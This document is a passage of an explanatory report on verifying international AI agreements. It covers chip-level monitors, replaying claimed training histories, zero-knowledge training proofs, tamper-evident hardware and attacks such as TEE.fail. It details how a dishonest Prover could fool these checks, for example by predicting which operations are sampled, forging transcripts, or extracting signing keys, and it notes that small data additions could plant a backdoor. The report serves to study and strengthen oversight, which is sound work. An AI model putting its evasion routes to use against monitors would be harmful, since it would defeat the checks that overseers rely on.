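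### Inputs that disappear too soon

A monitor can recheck an operation only while it has the inputs. Software often reuses memory as soon as a kernel finishes, and a weight update normally overwrites the old weights. The monitor needs 4 milliseconds to read the matrices in the 8,192 example at 100 GB/s, and by then the GPU could have started nine more multiplications.

Copying the inputs before the operation begins would preserve them, but it might also reveal to the Prover which operations will be checked. The Prover could then do those honestly and cheat on the rest. Announcing the choice only after the output is complete would be safer. The software would then have to keep the three matrices, about 0.4 GB, until the monitor had read them. For weight updates, it would have to write the new values without overwriting the old ones, perhaps one section at a time to save memory.

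These rules would restrict how developers write their software. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could leave security holes, and that banning operations that are hard to check could make the chip less efficient. They propose first measuring exactly when kernels run and when they change the memory.

### Fused and non-repeatable kernels

Developers often fuse several operations into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Attention is a common example. For a text of 8,192 tokens, it compares every token with every other one, producing a table of 67 million scores. It then turns each row into weights that add up to one and uses them to average another set of numbers. A fused kernel keeps the scores on the die, so the monitor has only the inputs and the final output.

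Freivalds' test can't check the whole kernel, because turning scores into weights isn't a matrix multiplication. Alpay and Başaran instead recomputed the scores and weights with 32-bit numbers, confirmed that each row of weights added up to one, and compared the final output with the GPU's. When they inserted an error that was the same on every run, the relative difference rose from 0.2% to 22%. Their test used a smaller problem than a real model would.

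A monitor could do less computation by recomputing only a few rows of the output. If each token's data contains 128 numbers, one row takes about 4 million operations, compared with 34 billion for all 8,192 rows. The monitor needs a declaration of everything the kernel does, but it doesn't need the intermediate results.

Some kernels also give slightly different results each time they run. In Alpay and Başaran's tests, matrix products on Blackwell were identical in all 24 repetitions. Results varied, by less than 0.01%, only for kernels in which many threads add numbers to the same locations in no fixed order. To check these kernels, the researchers gave each location a random weight and compared the weighted total of the inputs with that of the outputs. A deliberate error that was the same on every run raised the relative difference between the two totals to about 0.08%, more than 7,000 times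 its usual size. Kernels that use random numbers are easier to check if the Prover declares the seed.

Rechecking is harder when information stays inside the GPU and affects a later result. If the monitor can't read that information, it can't determine whether a different answer is an error or the correct result of an input it doesn't have.

### Samples and probes that the Prover can predict

If the Prover knew which one operation in 192 the monitor would recheck, it could do that one correctly and cheat on the other 191. The monitor therefore needs its own source of random numbers, and its memory reads must not reveal its choice too early.

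The probe in Freivalds' test must also be unpredictable. Alpay and Başaran changed a product by 50% in a way that a known probe would miss, and the test accepted it. They then made the same change to the output of four chips that normally gave identical results. The altered outputs still matched, and the test accepted all four.

They solved this by calculating the probe from a hash of the output, so any change to the output also changes the probe. All four false results then failed. This lets anyone repeat the test later, but a Prover can keep trying different false outputs until one passes. With only eight probes of zeros and ones, a carefully chosen error could pass after a few hundred attempts. A monitor with a secret random generator can avoid this by fixing the output first and choosing the probe afterwards, as *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* also requires.

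### Work that nobody declared

Even if every check passes, the monitor has confirmed only the operations on the Prover's list. *Seal, Then Sample* states that even checking every declared part of a calculation with its method doesn't prove how much computing the hardware did.

The chip in the 8,192 example could perform about 2,270 products a second. If the Prover declares 1,500 and all of them are correct, about a third of the chip's time remains unexplained. The chip may have been waiting for data or running a forbidden job that the Prover didn't declare. Rechecking more of the 1,500 products can't show which, so the Verifier needs other evidence of how busy the chip was.

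## Testing a claimed training history against snapshots

The weights in a snapshot are the result of every training step before it. A developer who repeats a run with the same code, starting weights and data order gets nearly the same weights, while a different history would almost certainly give different ones. Shavit uses this to turn one hashed shard into evidence about months of training. The Prover has to explain the shard with a *training transcript*, which contains the settings of the run (including its random seed), the training data in order, and regular checkpoints. The Verifier then tests the transcript:

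1. The Prover commits to the transcript by handing over hashes of it.
2. The Verifier picks a few segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, retrains on the listed data, and arrives at its own version of the checkpoint at the end.
4. It measures the distance between its version *W*′ and the claimed version *W*, written ‖*W* − *W*′‖. This is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The segment passes if the distance is below a threshold.
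5. It also retrains from the last checkpoint before the snapshot up to the step when the monitor took the snapshot. It cuts out the shard that the chip held and compares it with the Prover's stored copy, which must match the logged hash exactly.

If the transcript passes, the Verifier can use it to add up the computation in the run and examine the data. A missing transcript for a snapshot counts against the Prover. A lone shard from a small run looks just like one from a large run, so the Prover has to keep transcripts of small runs too.

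### Proof-of-Learning and the stricter version

Retraining random segments began as a way to settle who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) considered a thief who has a model's final weights and training data, but not the random choices made in the original run. The thief wants to claim the model without training it, so the test only has to make forging a history take at least as much computation as honest training. The researchers argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least that much.

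Shavit's Prover is harder to stop because it carried out the forbidden run itself, so it has a true transcript to edit. It may also be willing to use more resources to hide the run than it used to carry it out. Shavit calls the stricter requirement *Proof-of-Training-Transcript*. A method is *J*-efficient if the Verifier's check takes at most *J* time. It is *F*-hard if no forger working for less than *F* time can produce a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings and still has more than a small chance of passing. Shavit left the search for a provably secure method to future work.

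*PoLO* (2025) describes a version of Proof-of-Learning that embeds a chain of watermarks in the model as it trains, and reports that a forgery takes 1.1 to 4 times the resources of an honest proof. That is enough to deter a thief, but a government hiding a forbidden training run might be willing to use four times the resources.

The original Proof-of-Learning test can also be fooled. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites several groups that produced false proofs with little computation, and one that considers the weaknesses systemic and expects that fixing them fully will require a better understanding of optimisation. In these attacks, the forger may choose convenient starting weights, make up or reorder data to push the weights in a chosen direction, or join parts of two different runs. The forger has room to do this because the test's threshold must be loose enough to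 accept honest repeats that don't match exactly.

### Limiting which histories count

A Prover free to choose its starting weights could claim that the weights in a snapshot were random starting weights and that no training had happened yet. It could also present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator. The Verifier can then generate the weights from the same seed and check that they match.

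Shavit also proposes that the chip log a hash of the settings and the ordered data before training begins. At that point, the Prover doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce or when the monitor will take a snapshot.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combine the two ideas by calculating the seed from the dataset:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₐ), *r*).

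Here H is a hash function, each *d* is one item of training data, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the Prover chooses, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the Prover changes a single bit of one item, it gets an unrelated seed and therefore a different order. If the Prover replaced its real dataset with a cleaner one after training, the checkpoints would no longer fit the order the new dataset requires.

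The Verifier has another advantage, because the Prover must commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Testing which data the model learned from

Retraining is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper tests that could cover every segment. They found that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure

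*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*,

where the loss is the model's prediction error and held-out text is text that the model never trained on. On average, *M* is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then slowly falls. If the Prover lists text that the model didn't train on in that segment, the peak is missing.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and simulated several kinds of cheating:

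- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and the model showed no lasting memory of the text it had supposedly trained on before it.
- **Inventing checkpoints between two real ones.** This smoothed out the jump, but the invented checkpoints lacked the usual peaks in *M*.
- **Leaving out declared data.** The researchers removed 5%, 50% or 95% of the data from a segment. A test on 1% of the data could tell even the smallest removal from honest training.
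- **Adding undeclared data.** The memory test can't detect this, because the Verifier doesn't have the extra text. But when the researchers added 5% of computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment exposed the difference.

Testing 1% of the data in every segment would take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of published models, and was clearer in the model with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

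These results are encouraging, but the runs were very small. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token, training GPT-2 took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, roughly 15 million times less than the 10^26 FLOPs run in the earlier inspection example. The tests also miss small amounts of added data, which could be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Choi and colleagues don't claim the tests are provably secure.

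### How much training to repeat

Suppose a model with 405 billion weights trains for a million steps over 100 days on 10,000 chips. The Prover saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or every 2.4 hours, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. Including the optimiser data, each checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, or 4.9 TB, so the full set takes 4.9 PB.

If *F* of the *N* segments are false and the Verifier replays *n* of them, the chance that it misses every false one is

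C(*N* − *F*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The table assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it.

| Segments replayed | Share of training repeated | Chance of missing 1 false segment | Chance of missing all of 10 | Chance of missing all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% | 82% | 12% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
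| 100 | 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.0015% |
| 300 | 30% | 70% | 2.8% | Effectively zero |

Replaying 5% of the segments is enough to catch a Prover that lied about a tenth of the run. But a Prover that joins two runs needs only one false segment, and replaying a random 5% would miss it 95% of the time. The Verifier should first run the tests that need little compute on every segment, then replay the suspicious segments and some of the rest at random.

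If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days, the monitors log about 100 hashes during each segment. The Prover would struggle to invent a false history of the weights that matches all these hashes. It could more easily lie about the data and settings that produced the true weights, and replay checks for such lies.

More frequent checkpoints shorten each replay but take more storage. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a Verifier could replay 50 segments, only 0.5% of the training, and have a 99.5% chance of exposing a Prover that falsified a tenth of the segments, but the checkpoints would take up 49 petabytes. A checkpoint every 20,000 steps would reduce storage to 0.24 petabytes but divide the run into just 50 segments. If five of them were false, a Verifier that replayed ten segments, or 20% of the run, would still have a 31% chance of missing all five.

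Checking during the run avoids much of this storage. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) calculate a small fingerprint of the weights at every update by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashing the result. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights, which makes it easier to detect by replay. The system replays a few randomly chosen updates soon after they happen, then frees the memory. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In a training run at the largest size, the system added at most 19% to the time and 11% to the memory used.

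Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on a small program on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge what the program does. They protect the program by obfuscating its code, which probably wouldn't stop a government. A memory-level monitor might do the same job in better-protected hardware.

### Why honest repeats differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Badash and colleagues give an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

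GPUs split their work among thousands of threads, and how they split it varies by type of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that training runs on three types of GPU diverged even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. They fixed this by calculating in a more precise format and rounding after each operation. When a number was close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer recorded which way it rounded and the auditor rounded the same way. All three GPUs then produced identical weights, but the larger of the two models tested had only 117 million parameters.

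Another solution is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that does this across different GPUs, to help resolve disputes over outsourced training. Developers also want repeatable runs for their own purposes, such as diagnosing unstable training, and *DASH* (2026) describes bitwise identical training as increasingly standard in industry. Its method makes the backward pass of repeatable attention up to 28% faster.

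*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for exactly repeatable training of a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. The overhead is much higher if the chips split individual matrices between them, because the repeatable way of combining their results loses 64–89% of the bandwidth. The paper proposes writing special software for this.

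Exact repeatability would simplify the scheme. The Verifier could compare hashes instead of measuring distances, which would leave a forger no tolerance to exploit. The Prover also wouldn't need to store every snapshot, because it could regenerate the weights from the nearest checkpoint. But the Verifier would probably have fewer chips than the Prover, and its software would still have to add everything in the original order.

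Until then, the Verifier needs a good threshold. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients instead of weights, because some training methods shrink large gradients before they reach the weights, which can hide a deviation. They measured how much honest gradients differed across ten types of GPU, using the whole spread of differences rather than a single distance. With fixed training settings, the test rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. Even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, it defeated every attack they tried, including one designed to stay within the threshold. The original Proof-of-Learning test failed against that one even when it checked every step.

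*OVIG* added 14.3% to the total computation. It covers only further training of existing models, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser's stored data. If 0.5% of honest segments fail the test, a Verifier that replays 50 of them has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, so it would need to repeat any failed test before accusing anyone.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which outside machines generated answers with recent weights while the main servers kept training and sending out new checkpoints. Systems like this typically reject answers from outdated weights. The data for step 5,000 therefore doesn't exist until shortly before that step, and nobody can commit to it before the run.

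This removes an important defence, because the commitment relies on the Prover not knowing the weights when it chooses the data. In reinforcement learning, the Prover knows the weights, so it could choose answers that steer the model in a particular direction. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to this kind of training.

The Prover could still commit to everything that produces the answers, including the starting weights, questions, random seeds and scoring program. If the software is deterministic, these commitments fix the answers, and the Verifier can regenerate a sample of them. Answers that depend on a web search or a person's reply would need a separate record.

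Repeatable generation used to be very slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one set of repeatable kernels reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34% and helped make an entire reinforcement learning process repeatable. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes the generating and training software produce results that match to the last bit, even when they split the model over different numbers of chips.

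These guarantees don't yet hold everywhere. *Vosti* (2026) reports tests of the repeatable modes in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four setups passed every comparison. In the fourth, the results of reading a text in one pass matched those of generating it token by token in only 3 of 384 cases. A Verifier would want to read a finished answer in one pass because that is much faster than generating it again.

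A looser check may be enough to identify the weights behind an answer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which each machine takes 32 of the model's internal values for every token, rounds them coarsely and reduces them to a four-byte sketch. A validator compares the sketches with its own, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This can show that an answer came from the right checkpoint, but a Prover that had not committed to the random seeds could still generate many answers and submit only the one it liked.

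### A cluster that both sides trust

Everything so far requires someone to handle the Prover's weights, data and code. Shavit would do this on a trusted cluster with no outside connection, much like the jointly trusted data centre mentioned earlier. The Prover loads the real files onto the cluster, which checks them against the transcript's hashes, retrains the chosen segments, and reports whether they passed. The cluster can also test whether the model or its data breaks a rule. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial retraining in such a data centre can verify practically all properties of a training run.

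In the 405-billion-weight example, repeating 5% of the run takes 50,000 chip-days. A cluster of 500 chips would need 100 days, which is how long the original run took. The cluster would be expensive to build and guard. It would also need chips similar to the Prover's, which could be hard to obtain if the Prover designs its own.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to make the trusted cluster smaller. The Prover would retrain a chosen segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints much closer together, and the Verifier would then choose a short piece of that segment to test. If the Prover saved a checkpoint every ten steps, the cluster would need to repeat only ten steps instead of 1,000.

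The cluster reruns whatever code the Prover declares, including deceptive code. If the declared program copies finished weights out of the training data, as in the trick described earlier, the replay will match the snapshots perfectly. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the unsolved research problems.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof might let the Verifier check the training without a trusted cluster. This kind of cryptographic proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. For example, a Prover could publish hashes of its weights and dataset and prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that does this and then lets an auditor ask further questions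 about the hidden data and weights.

The difficulty is that proving each training step takes a long time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. At 250 seconds per step, proving a million steps one after another would take almost eight years.

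Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something more limited. The Prover commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the Prover proves how well the model performs on them. This could show that the model refuses dangerous requests, for instance, but it provides no evidence about how the Prover trained it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs about the largest training runs are feasible if they don't have to cover every operation. In their design, the Prover commits to its data, starting weights and model design, then hashes selected intermediate results throughout the run. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the Prover repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a proof program. The program checks that the results match the earlier hashes and verifies a random sample of the arithmetic,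 using the same number formats as the GPU.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 | 15 minutes | Measured |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds | Measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Performance of finished weights | 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | Measured for the main operations |
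| Liang and colleagues | Performance of finished weights | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Measured for the main operations |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Random steps of a full training run | 405 billion weights | 2–10% added to training | Estimated |

The 2–10% overhead in the last row is far below an estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues, in which proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The lower figure excludes the overhead of producing the proofs, and most of it comes from the repeatability overhead measured on the much smaller Llama model. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or traffic over NVLink. The researchers list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, compared with six to ten for new verification chips.

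## Judging whether the monitor's own reports can be trusted

Replaying a training run only checks the Prover's account against hashes that a monitor signed earlier. If the Prover can get false hashes signed, the replay will confirm a false account.

Suppose the Verifier receives a memory certificate from chip 4417 with a valid signature. The signature proves that somebody used chip 4417's private key. To conclude that the chip held the data, the Verifier also has to make four assumptions.

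| What must be true | What the Prover could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The key never left the device | Sign invented reports on an ordinary computer |
| The monitor's logic matches the published design | Use a version that skips some addresses |
| The readings come from the memory that the GPU uses | Feed approved weights to an honest monitor |
| The chip that inspectors examine is the chip that ran the job | Show them a clean chip and run the job on another |

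The Prover has to break only one of these, but must do so on every chip it wants to hide. If each chip has its own key, hiding the 314-chip run in Shavit's example means defeating 314 monitors. A flaw that software can exploit on every chip is therefore much worse than a laboratory attack that takes a month per chip.

### Protecting the key and the firmware

The safest key is one the device generates itself. O'Gara and colleagues consider it less secure to generate the key elsewhere, copy it to the device and delete the original, because somebody might keep a copy. According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the H100's security processors can read the identity key in its fuses. A Verifier would also want to know whether factory equipment ever held that key.

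A key can leak without anyone opening the chip, because the time or power a circuit uses to sign a message may depend on the key. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for storing keys, even though the module had a high security certification. They also note that NVIDIA's GPUs have no such dedicated module. Adding one, or strengthening it later, could delay the whole chip, which gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to avoid doing either.

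Secure boot protects the monitor's logic only if it includes rollback protection and can withstand attempts to disturb the chip's voltage during the signature check. With rollback protection, the chip refuses any firmware whose version number is lower than the one stored in its secure memory. Petrie and Aarne describe a common defence against voltage attacks, which is to repeat the check several times and compare the results.

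All of this depends on a root of trust, the small circuit that starts first and checks everything after it. Shavit recommends open-source designs for this circuit so that a Verifier who distrusts the chip's maker can examine them. Publishing the design helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't make a chip harder to attack physically or prove that the factory built the published design.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to rely less on the factory. The monitor could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure is easier to inspect, and changing the layout from chip to chip would make it hard to plant a backdoor in advance. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions and take a majority vote, although each extra processor is another part someone could use for sabotage.

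### The 2025 attack on DDR5 memory

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory, recorded the traffic, and used it to extract secret keys. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. Earlier attacks of this type had worked only on older DDR4 memory.

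Some of the stolen keys were used to sign attestations. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor, so the researchers could also defeat the GPU's attestation without touching the GPU's own memory. They could then run AI jobs without the protection that the attestation was supposed to prove.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepts that the attack exposed encrypted data but plans no fix, because it says trusted execution environments aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel gave the same reason. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), objects that physical access is exactly the threat such systems are supposed to withstand. NVIDIA is also in an awkward position, because two months earlier Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed stopping interposers on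 the PCIe and DDR links among the goals of its confidential computing, while excluding "sophisticated physical attacks".

AMD's position is of little use to a Verifier, because the Prover owns the building and employs the guards. It may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's guards.

### Memory with its own keys

A monitor also needs to know that it is reading the real memory. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2022), in *SecDDR*, propose giving each memory module an identity of its own:

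1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chips that hold the module's error-correction data, and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the module proves its identity to the processor, and the two agree on a temporary key.
3. Both sides count every transfer.
4. The processor computes a tag for each piece of data it writes. While the tag travels to or from the module, the sender masks it with a number that depends on the temporary key and the current count.
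5. When the processor reads the data back, it unmasks the tag and checks it.

If an attacker records a transfer and replays it later, the count will have advanced and the check will fail. The check also fails if someone removes a module, freezes it to preserve its contents and plugs it back in later. In simulations, the scheme slowed the machine by less than 1% compared with encryption alone.

*SecDDR* detects altered data, but an attacker can still observe the traffic, so it wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail by itself. It is also designed for ordinary server memory, and nobody has announced HBM stacks that work this way. The idea would transfer naturally to HBM, because a base die with its own key could sign on behalf of its stack.

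Keys in the parts would also make them harder to swap. O'Gara and colleagues describe *component pairing*, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. They cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, so businesses already move parts between products.

Inspectors can similarly use the chip's key to identify it. A serial number on the package is easy to copy, so they should send the chip a fresh challenge and check the signed answer against a register of public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching the factory publish its own copy of the register, so that anyone can compare the copies.

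### Seals and enclosures

The Verifier can put the chip, the server or the whole rack inside a protective enclosure. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A *tamper-responsive* one detects the intrusion and responds immediately, for example by wiping the signing key. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use, as long as the Prover couldn't open many devices unnoticed. Guarantees about future use need a response that disables the chip, because otherwise a Prover that no longer minds being caught could remove the monitor and keep using the chip.

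Tamper-responsive enclosures often have a fine conductive mesh in the walls. Sensors measure its electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. The sensors need power at all times, including during shipping, so the device needs a battery.

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) can do part of the job without one. Every mesh differs slightly from the others when it is made, and a circuit can measure these differences and calculate a key from them. The device uses that key to encrypt its signing key. If someone cuts the mesh while the power is off, the measurements change, and the device can no longer recover the signing key. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key might take seconds, so active sensors are still needed to catch a fast attack while the device is running. The key also passes through ordinary wires and registers, where an attacker who gets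 past the mesh might read it.

The best enclosures have a good but short public record. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Manufacturers publish little about their defences, and Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat even the best ones, at an unknown price per device.

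These products protect small cryptographic processors, while an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Coolant or air has to cross the enclosure wall, and so do fast data links. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both as unsolved problems. One idea is to keep a closed loop of liquid inside and pass only heat through the wall.

Repairs and false alarms are further problems. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has a 98% chance of needing at least one, so the operator would have to break the seal or install spares beforehand. If a data centre has 10,000 enclosures and each gives one false alarm in ten years, it will have about three false alarms a day. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to an inspector's visit, but not if it destroys the chip.

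### How much HBM's position helps

Petrie credits the guarantee chiplet with "inherent physical tamper-resistance due to its integration geometry". Ordinary server memory sits on removable modules, which makes it easy to insert a device. A chiplet under an HBM stack would sit inside the accelerator's package, where the connections are microscopic and there is no socket.

Other researchers agree that this is a difficult place to attack. Gu and colleagues say that probing HBM inside the package has a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to strip away layers, tap connections a few micrometres wide or smaller, and keep the system running at full speed. But both teams excluded such attacks from their studies for these reasons, so neither tested them.

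A laboratory with enough money can get inside a memory stack. For *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, TechInsights removed a 12-layer stack from a current accelerator and examined it with X-rays, cross-sections, an electron microscope and delayering (removing one layer of the chip at a time). This destroys the stack, and studying a dead chip is much easier than reading signals from a live one. The findings could still help an attacker plan where to probe the next stack.

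Attacks that destroy the chip are of limited use for hiding work. If the Prover ruins chip 4417 while extracting its key, it can sign reports for 4417 but can't run anything on it. To hide a forbidden job on 4417, the Prover needs both the key and a working chip.

Putting the chiplet inside the package also doesn't protect against some other attacks. The chiplet would get its power from outside, so an attacker might disturb the voltage without opening the package. A firmware bug would be just as dangerous there as anywhere else, and a backdoor added before assembly would be sealed inside the package too.

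Petrie's claim is therefore a plausible argument from geometry, but no one appears to have published a physical test of it. An assessor should ask for one before relying on the claim. A useful test would give working packages to several independent laboratories and report how many packages they compromised, how many they destroyed, how long each attempt took, and whether later packages were easier to compromise than the first.

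The chiplet might also help detect tampering with its own package. Alterations to a chip slightly change the impedance of the network that distributes power, and *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) reports that even scratching a chiplet's surface has a measurable effect. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a sensor on one trusted chiplet that uses this effect to check the neighbouring chiplets and the interposer beneath them. The researchers tested it against hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip), but on an FPGA made of chiplets, not a data-centre GPU.

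### Trusting the factory

A seal doesn't help if the chip left the factory with a backdoor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that an international body oversee production. Its representatives would watch through cameras and might have to authorise any change to the design the machines produce. Laboratories would image finished chips in detail and compare them with the published design. Independent researchers would also receive randomly chosen devices to attack.

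To get past these safeguards, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, put backdoors in particular batches, rig the random selection so that those chips went to a testing site it controlled, and hope that nobody picked one for the final tests. This would be difficult, but a state with the factory on its territory would have many chances to try.

Checking one component with an electron microscope can take several hours and often requires opening the package, which usually makes the chip unusable. As with blocks of a dataset, a 95% chance of catching a backdoor in 1% of the chips requires checking 300 chosen at random, which would take 1,500 hours of microscope time at five hours each. The examiner also has to recognise the backdoor, which O'Gara and colleagues expect to get harder as chips become more complex.

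Samples taken at the factory can't show what the Prover did afterwards, so the Verifier should also take some chips from working racks, chosen on the day, and replace them for the owner.

### Why the Prover might fear the monitor

A device that reads every weight would be well suited to spying. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen. O'Gara and colleagues attribute its failure to concerns about privacy and about weaknesses that could cause leaks. A government asked to put a rival's monitor in its military data centres would have the same concerns, with more at stake.

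The Prover could also realistically fear that a guarantee chiplet might be used to shut down its accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator, which would prevent it from working without a valid licence. A guarantee chiplet needn't include anything like this, but the Prover would want proof that it didn't.

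Defenders of such monitors have three main answers. The first is to publish the design so that the Prover can look for hidden functions. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies may resist this because it could expose their trade secrets or show attackers where to look. They suggest publishing only the monitor's design and keeping the rest of the accelerator private. Even then, the Prover has to check that its chips match the design, so it needs random samples as much as the Verifier does.

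The second answer is to let the monitor communicate only by sending short signed results through the Prover's own equipment. The Prover could delay each message, check its format, recompute the hash from its own copy of the memory, and refuse to forward anything unexpected.

This leaves very little room for a leak. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and a rigged monitor could replace that number with 32 bytes of stolen data. An accomplice who knew the signing key could then recover the data. At the earlier rate of 1,000 certificates a day, stealing a 16 GB model this way would take almost 1,400 years, but a password or an encryption key would fit in a single signature. Methods that allow only one valid signature for each message would prevent this.

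A hidden radio would bypass the official channel. *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026) studied a related danger, in which a chiplet with an antenna picks up electrical activity from its neighbour. They simulated a small circuit that combined an 8-bit secret key with known inputs, then modelled the signal that would reach the antenna chiplet. The signal contained information about the neighbour's activity. An accelerator is much larger and noisier than this circuit, and the work did not use a real package. Still, the result suggests that a dishonest monitor might learn about more than the data on its own wires, and that the Prover should insist on a design without antennas.

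The monitor could also store secrets until someone collects it. Inspectors who take chips away for testing might carry data out, so the Prover will probably want the tests done on its own premises, or to erase or destroy the monitor's permanent storage first. Either arrangement limits how freely the Verifier can examine the chip.

The third answer is to have rival parties watch the factory together, which protects both the Prover and the Verifier. This works only if each side has enough expertise to notice a problem and the two haven't agreed to ignore it, and a third country that buys the chips may not trust either side.

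Some design choices would reduce the risk of remote shutdown. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) completely separates the circuits that respond to tampering from the processor that checks the rules, so that no message can trigger them. A monitor that only copies memory traffic has less power over the chip than one that must approve each transfer. But every update could add new functions, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips accept an update only if several parties have approved it. However, one party could then block an urgent security fix, leaving every monitor open to a known attack.

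### What to ask about a report

An assessor could work through these questions in order. A bad answer to an early one makes the later ones much less useful.

1. **Whose key signed it?** The public key should appear in a register that several parties made when the chip was manufactured. The assessor should also find out whether the key was ever outside the device.
2. **Who has had physical access since then?** A chip that spent a year in the Prover's unguarded building needs stronger protection than one behind seals and cameras.
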